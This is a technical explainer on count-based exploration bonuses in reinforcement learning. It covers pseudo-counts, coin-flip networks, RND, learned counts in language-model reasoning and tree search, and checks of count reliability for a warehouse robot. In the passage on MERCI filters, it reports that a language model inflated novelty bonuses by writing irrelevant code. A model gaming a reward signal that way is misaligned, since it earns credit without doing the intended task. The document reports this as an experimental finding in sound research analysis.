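Many systems keep training the embedding while they count. The exploration bonus then changes both because new states become familiar and because the features themselves change, as *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* notes for prediction-based bonuses. A count recorded under an old version of f may apply to different states under the new one.

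Even small changes to the network can make the counts wrong. Suppose each update flips each bit of a state's 64-bit code independently with probability 0.01. The state keeps its code through one update with probability 0.99⁶⁴, or about 0.53. After ten updates, the chance that none of its bits has ever flipped is about 0.002. The robot then finds a count of zero for a place it has visited hundreds of times, and wastes effort as a result. Updates can also give a state the robot has never visited a code with a high count, which is a worse error.

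Tang and colleagues reduced this drift by training the autoencoder slowly and shortening its code. In the same example, a state with a 16-bit code keeps that code through one update with probability 0.85. However, a shorter code wrongly merges more states. Never Give Up limits the effect of drift by emptying its memory after every episode, which suits an exploration bonus but deletes the long record that a safety threshold requires.

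If counts must stay valid over time, the simplest remedy is to train the embedding and then freeze it. Random features also stay fixed, but *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* cautions that they may miss important information. If the embedding has to keep learning, the engineer can store the original observations and recount them after every update. Recounting the warehouse log takes 100 seconds at 1,000 images per second. Until the recount finishes, the robot should use the old embedding with the old counts, because looking up a new vector in the old table gives a number with no definite meaning.

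## Estimating counts with density models and prediction networks

The counters described so far all keep a record of past states in a table of cells, a list of vectors or a matrix. Other methods instead train a model on the states the agent visits and derive a count from the model's output, which lets them work directly on camera images. The engineer no longer has to choose cells or a radius, but the model still treats some states as alike, and how it does so is harder to inspect.

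### Counts from a density model

A density model assigns a probability to every possible state, based on the states in its training data. Training it on a state once more should raise that state's probability, and the rise should be smaller the more often the state has already occurred. Bellemare and colleagues turned this into a count. Let ρ be the model's probability for a state before one more round of training on it, and ρ′ the probability afterwards. They treat ρ as a fraction N/n, where both the count N and the total n are unknown, and require one visit to add one to each:

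ρ = N/n and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1).

The first equation gives n = N/ρ. Substituting this into the second and solving for N gives the pseudo-count

N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

Suppose the robot has been in a state on 2 of 100 steps, and the model's probabilities are simply the observed frequencies. Then ρ = 0.02 and ρ′ = 3/101 = 0.0297, and the formula gives N = 2. A model that learns more slowly might raise the state's probability only from 0.02 to 0.021 after one more visit. The formula then gives a count of about 20 and a total of about 980, although the robot has taken only 100 steps. Both models start with the same probability for the state, so the counts differ only because one more visit raises that probability by different amounts.

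For images, all probabilities are tiny, so the formula is close to 1/(ρ′/ρ − 1). Only the relative rise matters. A 10 per cent rise gives a count of about 10, and a 1 per cent rise gives about 100. The probability of an 84 by 84 image can easily be e⁻³⁰⁰⁰, which is too small for a 64-bit floating-point number, so a program has to work with logarithms. If the logarithm rises from −3,000 to −2,999.9, the count is about 9.5.

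Bellemare and colleagues call this rise in the logarithm the prediction gain and prove that it is at most 1/N. Kolter and Ng's result implies that the prediction gain, unlike 1/√N, would shrink too fast to serve as the bonus itself.

The formula also works only if ρ′ is higher than ρ. If training on a state leaves its probability unchanged, the count is infinite, and if the probability falls, the count is negative.

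To test whether pseudo-counts behave like real counts, Bellemare and colleagues used *Freeway*, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a road. Their density model predicts each pixel from nearby ones. The agent waited for 250,000 frames, walked upwards for 250,000, and then did both again. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and grew roughly in proportion to the real number of crossings. By the end, the chicken had reached the far side 1,285 times and had been at its starting position about 140,000 times. Both pseudo-counts were only a fraction of these figures, and their ratio was also wrong. The pseudo-count for crossing even rose slightly during the second wait, when the chicken never crossed, because the scenes at the start and the far side have much in common.

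Accurate probabilities are not enough to get the scale right. Consider a model that, after each step, moves its probabilities a fraction α of the way towards the latest state. Its pseudo-count works out at

N = ρ(1 − α)/α.

If α shrinks like 1/n, where n is the number of steps, this is the true count. Bellemare and colleagues point out that a model with α = n^(−2/3) also converges to the true frequencies but changes too fast for its counts to be comparable with real ones. After a million steps, a state with a frequency of 0.02 has had 20,000 visits, but its count under this model is about 200. With a constant α of 0.001, the count can never exceed 999. Neural networks often train with a constant step size, so their counts may have a similar ceiling.

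A density model therefore yields a real count only if its probabilities change at the same rate as the observed frequencies. Otherwise it yields only a novelty score, which was still enough to improve exploration in Atari games. The agent received a bonus of 0.05/√(N + 0.01), where the 0.01 keeps the bonus finite at N = 0. Within 50 million frames of training on *Montezuma's Revenge*, it learned to pass through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms, and one of five runs consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million frames. Earlier agents' average scores had mostly been close to zero.

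### The identity rule inside the model

Which states such an agent treats as the same depends on how the model generalises, not on a rule written in its code. If training on images of the aisle also raises the probability of images of the strip, the strip's count changes while the robot is elsewhere, as happened with the waiting chicken.

Ali Taïga and colleagues made this hidden rule explicit. By their definition, a density model merges two states if it always gives them nearly equal probabilities and changes both by nearly equal amounts. They also show that the pseudo-count for a cell stays within a constant factor of the number of visits to it if the model's probability for the cell and the change in that probability per visit both stay within constant factors of their true values. It follows from the formula for N that the count is too high when the probability is too high or rises too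 slowly, and too low in the opposite cases.

In MBIE-EB, the algorithm with the β/√N bonus, pseudo-counts that are ten times too low make the agent explore too much, and the limit on its number of bad steps becomes ten times as large. Pseudo-counts that are too high make the bonus disappear too early, which weakens the guarantee itself. For example, suppose a guarantee would otherwise hold with probability 0.95 in a problem with 1,000 pairs of cell and action that each need 100 visits. By the formula of Ali Taïga and colleagues, that probability falls to 0.86 if the counts are 11 per cent too high and to 0.45 if they are 25 per cent too high. If they are ten times too high, there is no guarantee left. A larger β can compensate, though it increases exploration, but only if the engineer knows how large the error can be.

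The definition itself also causes overcounting. Suppose a model merges ten states into one cell and gives each a tenth of the cell's probability. The cell has had 50 of the 100 visits so far, so each state has ρ = 0.05. One more visit to the cell raises each state's probability to 51/1,010, or 0.0505, and the formula gives a count of 96. A state that the robot may never have entered gets almost twice the count of its entire cell, which is 50. If the cell has had 90 of the 100 visits, the formula gives each state a count of 827. The excess is small for cells with few visits. If the cell has had 5 of the 100 visits, each state's count is 5.3.

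The cause is the assumption that a visit adds one to the total. When ten states share what the model learns, a visit to any of them raises all ten counts by one, so the total should go up by ten. With that correction, the example has N = 50 and n = 1,000, which gives exactly the probabilities above. In practice, the number of states that share learning is unknown, but the program can update the model with the same state a second time and use the resulting probability as the extra equation needed to solve for it.

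Ali Taïga and colleagues tested such counts on a grid of nine rooms, with a model that gave all positions in a room the same probability. The agent had to get from the bottom left to one of four squares at the top right. In the first 10,000 steps it collected more reward than an agent with exact counts. But the bonus gave it no guidance within a room, and with too few random actions it failed completely. Correcting the overcount made no noticeable difference here, so the failure came from treating each room as a single cell.

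### Coin-flip counts

Lobel and colleagues list three awkward requirements for computing density-based counts with a neural network: the model must output properly normalised probabilities, training on a state must never lower that state's probability, and the program must update the model exactly once per visit. The last requirement rules out the usual practice of training on random batches of stored steps. Their own method, the coin-flip network, avoids all three requirements.

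Each time the agent visits a state, the program labels the state +1 or −1 by flipping a fair coin. It then trains a network to predict the label from the state, with squared error as the loss. Because the flips are random, the network can do no better than to output the average of a state's labels. After one visit the average is +1 or −1. After many visits it is usually close to zero because the labels cancel out, so the size of the average can be used to estimate the count.

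If z is the average of n coin-flip labels c₁ to cₙ, then z² is the sum of all products cᵢcⱼ divided by n². The product of two different labels is 0 on average, and each of the n products of a label with itself is 1. The expected value of z² is therefore n/n² = 1/n.

Four visits give 16 equally likely sequences of labels. In 2 of them all labels agree, so z² = 1. In 8 of them three labels agree, so z = ±½ and z² = ¼. In the remaining 6 the labels cancel and z² = 0. The expected value of z² is therefore (2 × 1 + 8 × ¼)/16 = ¼, the reciprocal of the number of visits.

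A single coin is useless in practice because a state with four visits has a 3 in 8 chance of z² = 0, which gives an infinite count. The program therefore flips d coins per visit, and the network has d outputs. The average of their squares estimates the inverse of the count. With four coins, the averages after four visits might be 0.5, 0, 0.5 and −0.5. The average of their squares is 0.1875, so the estimated count is 1/0.1875, or about 5.3, instead of 4.

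More coins reduce this noise, but more visits do not. From the variance that Lobel and colleagues derive, the typical error of the estimated 1/n with d coins is about √(2/d) of the true value once n is large. The error is 32 per cent with 20 coins and 5 per cent with 800. Even if the network has learned every average perfectly, about 3 per cent of the states with 50 visits will have an estimated count of 100 or more when d = 20. A safety threshold of 100 visits would therefore need many more coins or a margin for error. After a single visit the estimate has no noise, because the square of +1 or −1 is always 1. Lobel and colleagues prove that no other distribution of labels with mean 0 and variance 1 gives a less noisy estimate.

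For a state visited n times, a fully trained network produces 1/n on average, so its output can be interpreted as a count. For states outside the training data, the count again depends on generalisation. If the network is linear, its expected squared output equals the unfamiliarity computed from a covariance matrix (with λ = 0), so it also gives the same false counts for new combinations of familiar features.

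The problem is more dangerous when a new state resembles nothing in the data, because an untrained network tends to output values near zero, which correspond to an enormous count. Lobel and colleagues solve this by adding the output of a second network with fixed random weights, scaled so that that output's average square is 1. As long as the trainable part outputs zero, the estimated count is then about 1. They also draw states with low estimated counts more often during training. Otherwise, a state with 1,000 visits would appear in the batches 1,000 times as often as a state with one, and the network would learn little about the rare states that matter for exploration.

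The coin-flip network was tested against true visit counts in a 42 by 42 grid world. The network received only an 84 by 84 image, while the program recorded the agent's position to keep the true counts. After 100,000 steps, the network's bonus was close to 1/√N, where N is the true count. A density-based count from PixelCNN, a neural model of images, had the wrong scale and gave states with one visit the same bonus as states with 25. Random network distillation followed the trend better than PixelCNN but with much more scatter than the coin-flip network. This is good evidence that the coin-flip network can recover a table of counts from pixels when such a table exists. It is weaker evidence that the method would work in the warehouse, where the difficult part is deciding which images should share a count.

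Lobel and colleagues then tested the bonus on nine exploration tasks. In three of them, a robot arm pushes, slides or lifts an object, and each of these tasks has three levels of difficulty. The coin-flip bonus beat random network distillation in six of the resulting nine variants and tied in one. It also won four of the five tasks with a walking robot in a maze or a robotic hand, by the widest margins on the two hardest. On the ninth task, *Montezuma's Revenge*, all the exploration methods did about equally well.

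Accurate counts helped in some tasks and made no visible difference in others. In the grid world, coin flips gave clearly more accurate counts than random network distillation, but the agent performed no better with them as long as its actions had predictable effects. It did perform better when the experimenters replaced some of its actions with random ones, and the same pattern appeared in a noisier version of *Montezuma's Revenge*. This fits the theory, since the 1/√N bonus is meant to make an agent repeat actions whose results vary.

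### Scores that do not convert into visits

Random network distillation, which Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses two networks. The first has fixed random weights and maps each observation to a vector. The second learns to reproduce the first network's output on the observations the agent visits. The bonus is the squared distance between the two outputs. This distance is small for familiar observations, because the second network has trained on them, and usually large for unfamiliar ones.

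Many other curiosity methods reward errors in predicting what happens next, and these errors never disappear when the outcome is random. In *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem in training, where a program that favours steps with large errors keeps replaying noisy ones after it has learned all it can from them. Random network distillation partly avoids this problem because its target depends only on the current observation. The second network could therefore learn the target perfectly in principle, although a screen of random static remains a problem.

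The distance between the two outputs has no fixed relation to the number of visits. If each visit removes 10 per cent of the remaining difference, the squared distance after 50 visits is about 0.00003 of its initial value. If each visit removes only 1 per cent, it is 0.37 of its initial value. Both curves fall exponentially rather than as 1/√n. Lobel and colleagues also found that the bonus in their grid world fell faster than 1/√n at high counts. The distance is a novelty score that can rank places by familiarity, but the engineer can't tell from it whether the robot has been in the strip 10 times or 100.

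Machado and colleagues (2020) instead used the successor representation, which lists, for each state, the expected discounted number of visits to every state starting from that one. Once the agent has learned the list, its entries add up to 1/(1 − γ) for every state, so the sum can provide information about counts only while learning is incomplete.

One version of the idea makes this precise by pretending that every state has had one extra visit that led nowhere. After n real visits to a state, the entries of its list add up to

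1 + γ · n/(n + 1) · m,

where m is the average sum for the states that follow it. The sum grows with n, but it also depends on m. With γ = 0.9, a state with 10 visits has a sum of 2.5 if the robot has visited all later states once, and 9.1 if it has visited them 1,000 times. In a table one could solve the formula for n, but anyone with a table already has the counts. A neural network only approximates the lists, so the size of its output is best treated as a novelty score. Lobel and colleagues note that PixelCNN counts outperformed this method on problems that need long sequences of exploratory actions.

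### Rewarding rare steps in a chain of reasoning

A coin-flip network can estimate counts within a language model's answer, where exact counts are useless, because it needs only a vector for each partial text. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Count Counts*, used this to train models on mathematics problems and database queries. Their method, MERCI, adds a bonus for unfamiliar reasoning to two existing training methods, GRPO and DAPO. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average, and DAPO is a refinement of GRPO.

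MERCI runs a second copy of the language model alongside the one in training. A small coin-flip network with 20 outputs, attached to the copy's last layer, estimates 1/N for every token of an answer. MERCI attributes the model's uncertainty about an answer entirely to the rewards, because adding a token to a text has only one possible result. It sums the estimated reward variances along the answer and then takes the square root of the total. For 100 tokens with a variance of 1 each, the total uncertainty is 10, whereas adding 100 separate bonuses would give 100.

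This argument has a gap when applied to mathematics, where the only reward comes after the final answer, so the reward for a token in the middle is not uncertain. Zhang and colleagues use 1/N as a stand-in, which they defend as practical when rewards are rare.

They also process the estimates heavily before using them. For mathematics, they keep only the 30 per cent of tokens with the highest values, drop isolated ones, and exclude program code. They then set an answer's bonus to zero if it is below the average for its group. They also cap the bonus so that it can raise a good answer's score by at most half and remove at most half of a bad answer's penalty, which means novelty alone never makes a wrong answer worth reinforcing.

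| Average score, per cent | GRPO | GRPO with MERCI | DAPO | DAPO with MERCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six mathematics tests, share of correct answers | 40.5 | 42.2 | 42.2 | 44.9 |
| Same tests, share of problems with at least one correct answer | 65.8 | 67.4 | 66.9 | 69.0 |
| Database queries, same source as training | 60.7 | 63.0 | 63.2 | 64.1 |
| Database queries, different source | 74.7 | 78.0 | 76.8 | 77.3 |

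The gains are consistent but modest. The largest, from 50 to 60 per cent on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a difference of three problems out of 30. On the database queries from a different source, the untrained model found a correct query within 16 attempts for 94.6 per cent of the questions. The figure fell to 82.9 per cent after training with GRPO and to 85.6 per cent with MERCI, so training narrowed the range of answers far more than the bonus widened it.

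The filters matter more than the counts. When Zhang and colleagues did not filter out code and other irrelevant text, the mathematics score under GRPO fell to 38.9, below the score with no bonus. Code is rare in mathematical answers, so the network marks it as novel, and the model can collect bonuses by writing some. This is similar to the example of the television showing static, except that here the model produces the irrelevant novelty itself.

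The true count of a line of reasoning is unknown, so the estimates were checked by inspection. High values fell mostly on unusual reasoning steps, mathematical terms and code, which suggests that the network detects some kind of rarity. The filtering, the comparison within groups and the cap turn the estimate of 1/N into a novelty score before it reaches the policy.

### Learned counts in tree search

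A later paper with the same first author, by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, uses coin-flip counts to decide which line of reasoning to continue. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of partial answers. It repeatedly follows promising branches from the root, adds a new continuation, completes the answer, and passes the result back up the branch. At each fork it usually picks the branch with the highest value of

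Q + c · √( ln(N + 1) / N_b ),

where Q is the average result of the branch so far, N the number of visits to the fork, N_b the number of visits to the branch, and c a constant.

A branch in a board game is a move, but in text two branches may make the same argument in different words, and each has its own counter. In one of the paper's trees, a branch with eight visits solves a problem by substitution, a second branch with one visit makes the same substitution in other words, and a third with one visit tries something else. The formula gives the second and third branches the same bonus, although the second repeats the first's substitution. This is a wrong split, which Zhang and colleagues call count fragmentation.

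Counting equivalent actions separately increases the reward lost to exploration. In a simplified setting with one decision, suppose the actions fall into groups, all actions in a group have the same reward, and the best action is in a group of its own. If every other group has m actions, the long-run loss is m times as high with a counter for each action as with one counter per group. When the actions in a group are different wordings of the same poor idea, for example, the search has to test each wording separately. The result assumes that the groups are correct, and a learned count only approximates them.

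The method keeps Q unchanged but replaces the visit counts in the bonus with estimates. A linear coin-flip network estimates 1/N for each token from the language model's own vectors. For each branch, the program takes the 30 per cent of tokens with the highest estimates, drops isolated ones, averages the estimates for the rest, and uses the reciprocal of that average as the branch's count. The network keeps learning throughout training and across problems. The program also uses the counts to choose what to train on, for example the 8 answers with the lowest counts out of 12 completed answers to a mathematics problem.

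The scale of these counts depends on the number of coordinates in the vectors as well as on the texts. For a fully trained linear network, the average of 1/N over its training data is the number of coordinates divided by the number of tokens. With 4,000 coordinates and 40 million tokens, the average is 1/10,000, whether the texts were varied or nearly identical. The counts can therefore show which branch is less familiar, but a count of 10,000 does not mean that a state was visited 10,000 times.

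Zhang and colleagues compared methods on five mathematics competitions, with two language models and 16 answers per problem.

| Training | Method of answering | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | Direct | 21.6 | 52.0 |
| DAPO with a bonus for uncertain tokens | Direct | 23.9 | 53.4 |
| DAPO with random network distillation | Direct | 21.8 | 53.1 |
| DAPO with MERCI | Direct | 23.5 | 53.8 |
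| Search with ordinary counts | Search with ordinary counts | 27.8 | 62.1 |
| Search with learned counts | Search with ordinary counts | 29.0 | 63.8 |
| Search with learned counts | Search with learned counts | 32.8 | 66.5 |

In the four rows with DAPO, a bonus based on how uncertain the model is about its next token, which needs no count, did slightly better than MERCI on one model and slightly worse on the other.

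Learned counts in the search made a larger difference. Using them throughout raised accuracy by 5.0 and 4.4 points over ordinary counts. The last two rows use the same trained model and differ only in the counts used while answering, which accounts for 3.8 and 2.7 points. On seven tests in which the model answers questions by looking up documents, the total gains were 2.3 and 1.7 points, and the counts used while answering contributed about half a point. Those search trees had fewer branches, averaging 1.8 at the first fork compared with 4.1 in mathematics, so there was less to share among them.

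It is less clear that shared counting explains the improvement. The coin-flip network no longer learns while the model answers test questions, so exploring a branch 50 times doesn't change the branch's count. An ordinary search bonus shrinks as the search visits a branch, and the calculation about separate and shared counters depends on that. The learned count instead acts as a fixed preference for reasoning that was rare in training, which evidently still helps.

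The direct test of sharing found only a weak effect. After 16 updates on one branch, the counts of other branches with the same reasoning rose by 5.5 per cent, while those of branches with different reasoning fell by 3.2 per cent. If each update counted as a visit, a shared counter starting at 100 would have risen by 16 per cent, and the counter for different reasoning would not have changed. In another test, Zhang and colleagues found that the branch with the closest count was also the closest in meaning, as measured by an embedding, in 24 to 29 per cent of cases, compared with 14 per cent by chance.

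The network takes vectors from the model being trained as input, so its counts also drift as that model changes. MERCI avoids this by using a separate copy, which requires running a second language model. A third option, used by a method called FETCH, is to group branches with similar meanings using a separate embedding model. This requires clustering during the search, but it produces explicit cells, so each cell can have an ordinary counter and a person can read its texts to see what the search has merged.

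## Checking whether a count can be trusted

An engineer can inspect the cells of a hand-made grid, but has to test a learned counter by giving it states and looking at the numbers it returns. Most tests are easiest in a simulator, which can put the robot in any state and report its exact position, speed and load. The table lists six checks in a sensible order.

| Check | What to measure | Good result | What a bad result points to |
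|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with true counts | Estimated and true count of each state, including unvisited ones | The two agree | A wrong scale, or high counts for unvisited states |
| Return to one state repeatedly | Its count, and that of a distant state | One more per visit; the distant state's count stays the same | A ceiling, drift, or learning that spreads between states |
| Change only irrelevant pixels | The count before and after | No change | Wrong splits |
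| Change only the danger | The share of pairs with separate counters | All pairs | Wrong merges |
| Predict held-out outcomes | The prediction error at each count | It falls roughly as 1/√n | Wrong merges, if the error levels off |
| Halve and double the cell width, radius or code length | The conclusion drawn from the counts | The same conclusion each time | A conclusion that depends on the setting |

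### True counts and repeated visits

The simulator's internal state also consists of real numbers, so even the "true" count requires dividing states into cells. The engineer should define these cells using the variables that matter for the count's purpose, independently of the counter under test. Lobel and colleagues used the squares of a grid world as cells and averaged the squared error of the bonus over the states the agent had visited. That average excludes unvisited states, where a falsely high count is most dangerous. The engineer should therefore also use the simulator to place the robot in, say, 1,000 unvisited states and check the count there.

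For a safety threshold, the most useful figure is the share of cells that the counter places above the threshold but whose true count is below it. If the counter places 400 cells above a threshold of 100 visits and 12 of them have had fewer than 100, the share is 3 per cent. The engineer should still check each of the 12 cells, because they may all be beside the stairwell.

A state's count should rise by one each time the agent visits it, whether it has had no visits, ten or a thousand, so all three cases are worth testing. Ordinary training should continue between visits, because learning about other states can also change the count. Some counters are too noisy to show the effect of a single visit. For example, a coin-flip network with 20 coins has an error of 32 per cent, which hides a rise from 50 to 51. Averaging the estimates of 1/n over 25 different states reduces the error to about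 6 per cent, which is small enough to check whether the counts double when the visits to each state are doubled.

A real robot can't return to exactly the same state, but it can park on the same mark 20 times. If the count for that mark's cell rises by only 12, the other 8 visits were probably counted in neighbouring cells.

### Pairs of states in the warehouse

The engineer can look for wrong splits by changing only the lighting, the sensor noise or the time on a wall clock. An embedding that gives every image the same vector passes this check, so the engineer also needs pairs of images that differ only in how dangerous the situation is.

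Here is how the two checks might turn out for the warehouse robot, with invented numbers. The counter hashes an embedding of a single camera frame, and the simulator produces 200 pairs for each kind of difference.

| Difference within each pair | Should they share a counter? | Pairs with separate counters |
|---|---|---|
| Bright or dim lights | Yes | 9 of 200 |
| 0.25 m or 0.15 m from the stairwell | No | 188 of 200 |
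| Standing still or driving towards the edge at 0.9 m/s | No | 0 of 200 |
| Empty tray or 40 kg load | No | 0 of 200 |

Lighting differences wrongly give nine pairs separate counters, which is tolerable because it only makes some counts too low. In the 12 pairs that wrongly share a counter despite their different distances from the stairwell, the robot was facing away from it, and both images show the same shelf. Retraining the embedding on single frames would not help, because a single frame doesn't show speed or load. The engineer should instead include the wheel speed, the load and the distance from the stairwell's edge in the key.

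Suppose an engineer tests 200 pairs of states of each kind that would be dangerous to merge, and the two states in every pair get separate counts. A small problem could remain, because a counter that merges 1.5 per cent of the pairs of one kind would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing the test for that kind. If the counter has no explicit cells, the engineer can visit one state of a pair 50 times and check whether the other state's count rises.

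### Prediction error and the count

The next check uses the robot's stopping distance, again with invented numbers. After a command to brake, an empty robot rolls 20 cm on average and a loaded one 32 cm. Individual stops vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The counter ignores the load, and the robot is loaded on half of its visits to each cell, so the cell's average settles at 26 cm, which is 6 cm off for both empty and loaded trips.

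The engineer measures the error in the prediction from n logged visits by repeating the stop many times in the simulator with the load fixed and comparing the average result with the prediction.

| Visits, n | Separate counters for empty and loaded | One shared counter |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.0 cm | 8.4 cm |
| 16 | 2.5 cm | 6.7 cm |
| 64 | 1.3 cm | 6.2 cm |
| 256 | 0.6 cm | 6.0 cm |

With separate counters, the error is 10/√n. With a shared counter, it is √(136/n + 36), where 136 = 10² + 6² is the variance of the mixed stops and 36 = 6² is the squared bias, which more visits do not reduce. If the robot brakes 30 cm from the stairwell, the shared average implies a 4 cm margin, but a loaded robot rolls 2 cm over the edge on average.

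The engineer can easily get this check wrong in two ways. If they compare the predictions with single stops, the error can't fall below the natural variation of 10 cm, so even a perfect counter appears to have a floor. If the held-out stops contain the same mixture of loads as the log, their average is also 26 cm, so the floor disappears and the engineer misses the wrong merge. The engineer must therefore keep the suspect variable fixed in the held-out data.

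The height of the error curve helps show whether the counts are on the right scale. At a count of 100, the error should be 1 cm. If it is 3.2 cm, the error expected after ten visits, the counts are probably ten times too high. An error that levels off as the count rises is a reason to look for a wrong merge but does not prove one, because it can have other causes, such as a prediction network that is too small or a floor surface that has changed since training.

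### Changing the scale

Halving a cell's width lowers its count, so the engineer has to compare the conclusions drawn at each width, not the counts themselves. Suppose a 0.5 m square with 120 visits passes a threshold of 100. Its four quarters average 30 visits each, so most or all of them would fail. The engineer then needs either more data or evidence, from the danger pairs and prediction errors, that nothing relevant changes within half a metre. Halving the cell's width in both position coordinates, heading and speed at once would divide the average count by 16, so it is better to change one variable at a time.

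If the count is used to measure coverage, the list of the ten least visited areas should stay roughly the same when states are grouped differently. With a hash, drawing new random directions is also a useful test. The hash counts of Tang and colleagues failed this kind of check on *Frostbite*, where doubling the code length turned a gain into a loss.

### Scores on *Montezuma's Revenge*

For years, researchers mostly judged exploration counts indirectly, by whether the agent scored higher on a hard game. Bellemare and colleagues called their success on *Montezuma's Revenge* "a strong indicator of the usefulness of pseudo-counts for exploration". *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021; first published in 2020) tested how far such gains carried over to other games.

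Ali Taïga and colleagues gave the same learning agent, Rainbow, four different bonuses. Two were pseudo-counts from the density models CTS and PixelCNN. The others were random network distillation (RND) and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), which rewards errors in predicting the next embedding. The baseline had no bonus and took a random action on a small share of steps. They tuned each bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge*, trained for 200 million frames, and compared average scores on the seven hard games.

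| Game | No bonus | CTS | PixelCNN | RND | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,028 | 4,652 | 5,199 | 2,796 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.7 | 33.6 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,442 | 1,338 | 1,246 | 1,333 |
| Pitfall | −5 | −7 | −11 | −2 | −36 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 5,277 | 12,211 | 19,422 | 26,364 |
| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,623 | 1,252 | 1,684 | 1,470 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,356 | 1,537 | 1,555 | 1,556 |

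The large gains on *Montezuma's Revenge* did not extend to the other six games, and every bonus did clearly worse than the baseline on *Gravitar*. Across 60 games, the bonuses helped on a few and hurt about as much on others. Tuning CTS and RND on five different games did not change this conclusion. Only RND improved further on *Montezuma's Revenge* when training continued to a billion frames.

These scores are dated, but they show why a gain on one game is poor evidence that a count is right. RND had the highest score on *Montezuma's Revenge*, although its bonus measures novelty rather than visits. Tuning can also hide an error in the scale of the counts. If every count is 100 times too high, making β ten times larger gives the same bonus. The best β was 0.0005 for CTS and 0.1 for PixelCNN, but the difference does not measure miscounting alone because PixelCNN had a second tuning constant.

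The learning agent also affects the scores. With Rainbow, each bonus scored higher on *Montezuma's Revenge* than in the paper that introduced it. Rainbow also replays surprising steps more often, which Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest may make a bonus redundant, so the lack of improvement on the other games does not show that the counts were wrong. The comparison may also be unfair to RND. An earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019), notes that it left out techniques critical to RND's original results.

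### Re-evaluations from 2025 and 2026

*The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni, 2025) compared exact and hashed counts in four small grid worlds, with five runs of 40 million frames each. Exact counts gave the best return in all four when the observations were compact codes for the nearby squares, but hashed counts did poorly in most when the observations were colour images. Kayal and colleagues attribute the poor results to irrelevant pixel detail, which is plausible, but they did not try other embeddings. Changing only irrelevant pixels would test the explanation directly.

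They also tracked the number of distinct observations separately from the share of grid positions the agent had visited. Comparing the two is an easy way to notice when they diverge, as they can in a large empty room where many positions look identical. Wide coverage did not guarantee a high return either. With the compact codes, a method that learns a set of distinguishable skills had the widest coverage on most tasks but generally the lowest return.

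The same bonus can have different effects depending on the rest of the agent. In a memory task in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026), three types of memory network were stuck at 0.50, the score for ignoring the cue they had to remember. With an episodic bonus, they reached the maximum score. Two other types, which already did better without the bonus, gained little.

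Novelty detectors warn when an agent is in an unfamiliar situation, and an engineer might try to use a low count the same way. But a detector can look accurate largely because its score drifts over the course of a run. Detectors are usually judged by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is chance. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, tested eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly in a lunar-landing task. One detector's AUROC was 0.90 on the raw scores but only 0.54 when they compared each abnormal step with the same time step of a normal run, because its score had mostly been drifting.

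A follow-up, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), covered 15 detectors and six environments. Eight of the detectors appeared to find anomalies in runs that contained none. In a pilot with one policy and unmatched time steps, taking the agent's actions into account seemed to raise AUROC by 0.09. With matched time steps and ten policies per environment, the gain was 0.010. The best detector by AUROC scored 0.958, but when set to catch 95 per cent of abnormal steps, it also flagged 12.8 per cent of normal ones.

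The same drift can spoil a check on counts. States late in a run often have low counts because fewer runs last that long. If every test image from the strip came from late in a run and every image from the aisle came from early on, a counter could seem to detect danger when it was only detecting how late the state occurred. The two states in each pair should therefore also come from the same time step.

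### What the checks miss

The six checks cover only the situations that someone thought to test. If nobody thinks of a wet floor, no pair will differ in wetness and no held-out stop will take place on water, so the counter can pass every check and still merge wet floors with dry ones. Success on one kind of change is also weak evidence of success on another. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, several detectors reliably found corrupted observations, but delayed observations and changes in the effects of actions remained difficult to detect.

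Random sampling can help find states that the engineer overlooked but the simulator can produce. If none of 3,000 randomly chosen steps from the warehouse log has a count that is too high, probably fewer than 0.1 per cent of all steps do. That could still mean nearly 100 steps in a log of 100,000, perhaps all in the strip. Sampling can't reveal variables that the simulator leaves out. To find those, the engineer could ask someone who did not design the counter, preferably someone who works in the warehouse, to list the hazards. The engineer should also repeat the checks whenever the embedding changes.

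### Useful counts and trustworthy counts

A count used only to encourage exploration may not need all this testing. It mainly has to rank states by familiarity, since tuning β corrects its scale, and the engineer can judge the final policy by its reward.

In their earlier analysis of state abstraction, Ali Taïga and colleagues note that Strehl and Littman used values of β between 0.01 and 0.05 in their experiments, as did Bellemare and colleagues. For 1,000 state-action pairs that each need 100 visits, with γ = 0.9 and a failure probability of 0.05, the theorem requires a β of about 28. Using 0.05 instead shrinks the bonus as much as multiplying every count by about 300,000 would. Bonuses this small still improved exploration, but without the theorem's guarantee.

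Exploration can tolerate only so much error in the count. If irrelevant noise keeps making familiar states look new, the bonus never fades, and *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a persistent bonus can bias the learned policy away from the best one. Exploring can also be dangerous on a real machine, even when the count is accurate. The robot has rarely visited the strip beside the stairwell, so an accurate bonus still rewards it for going there.

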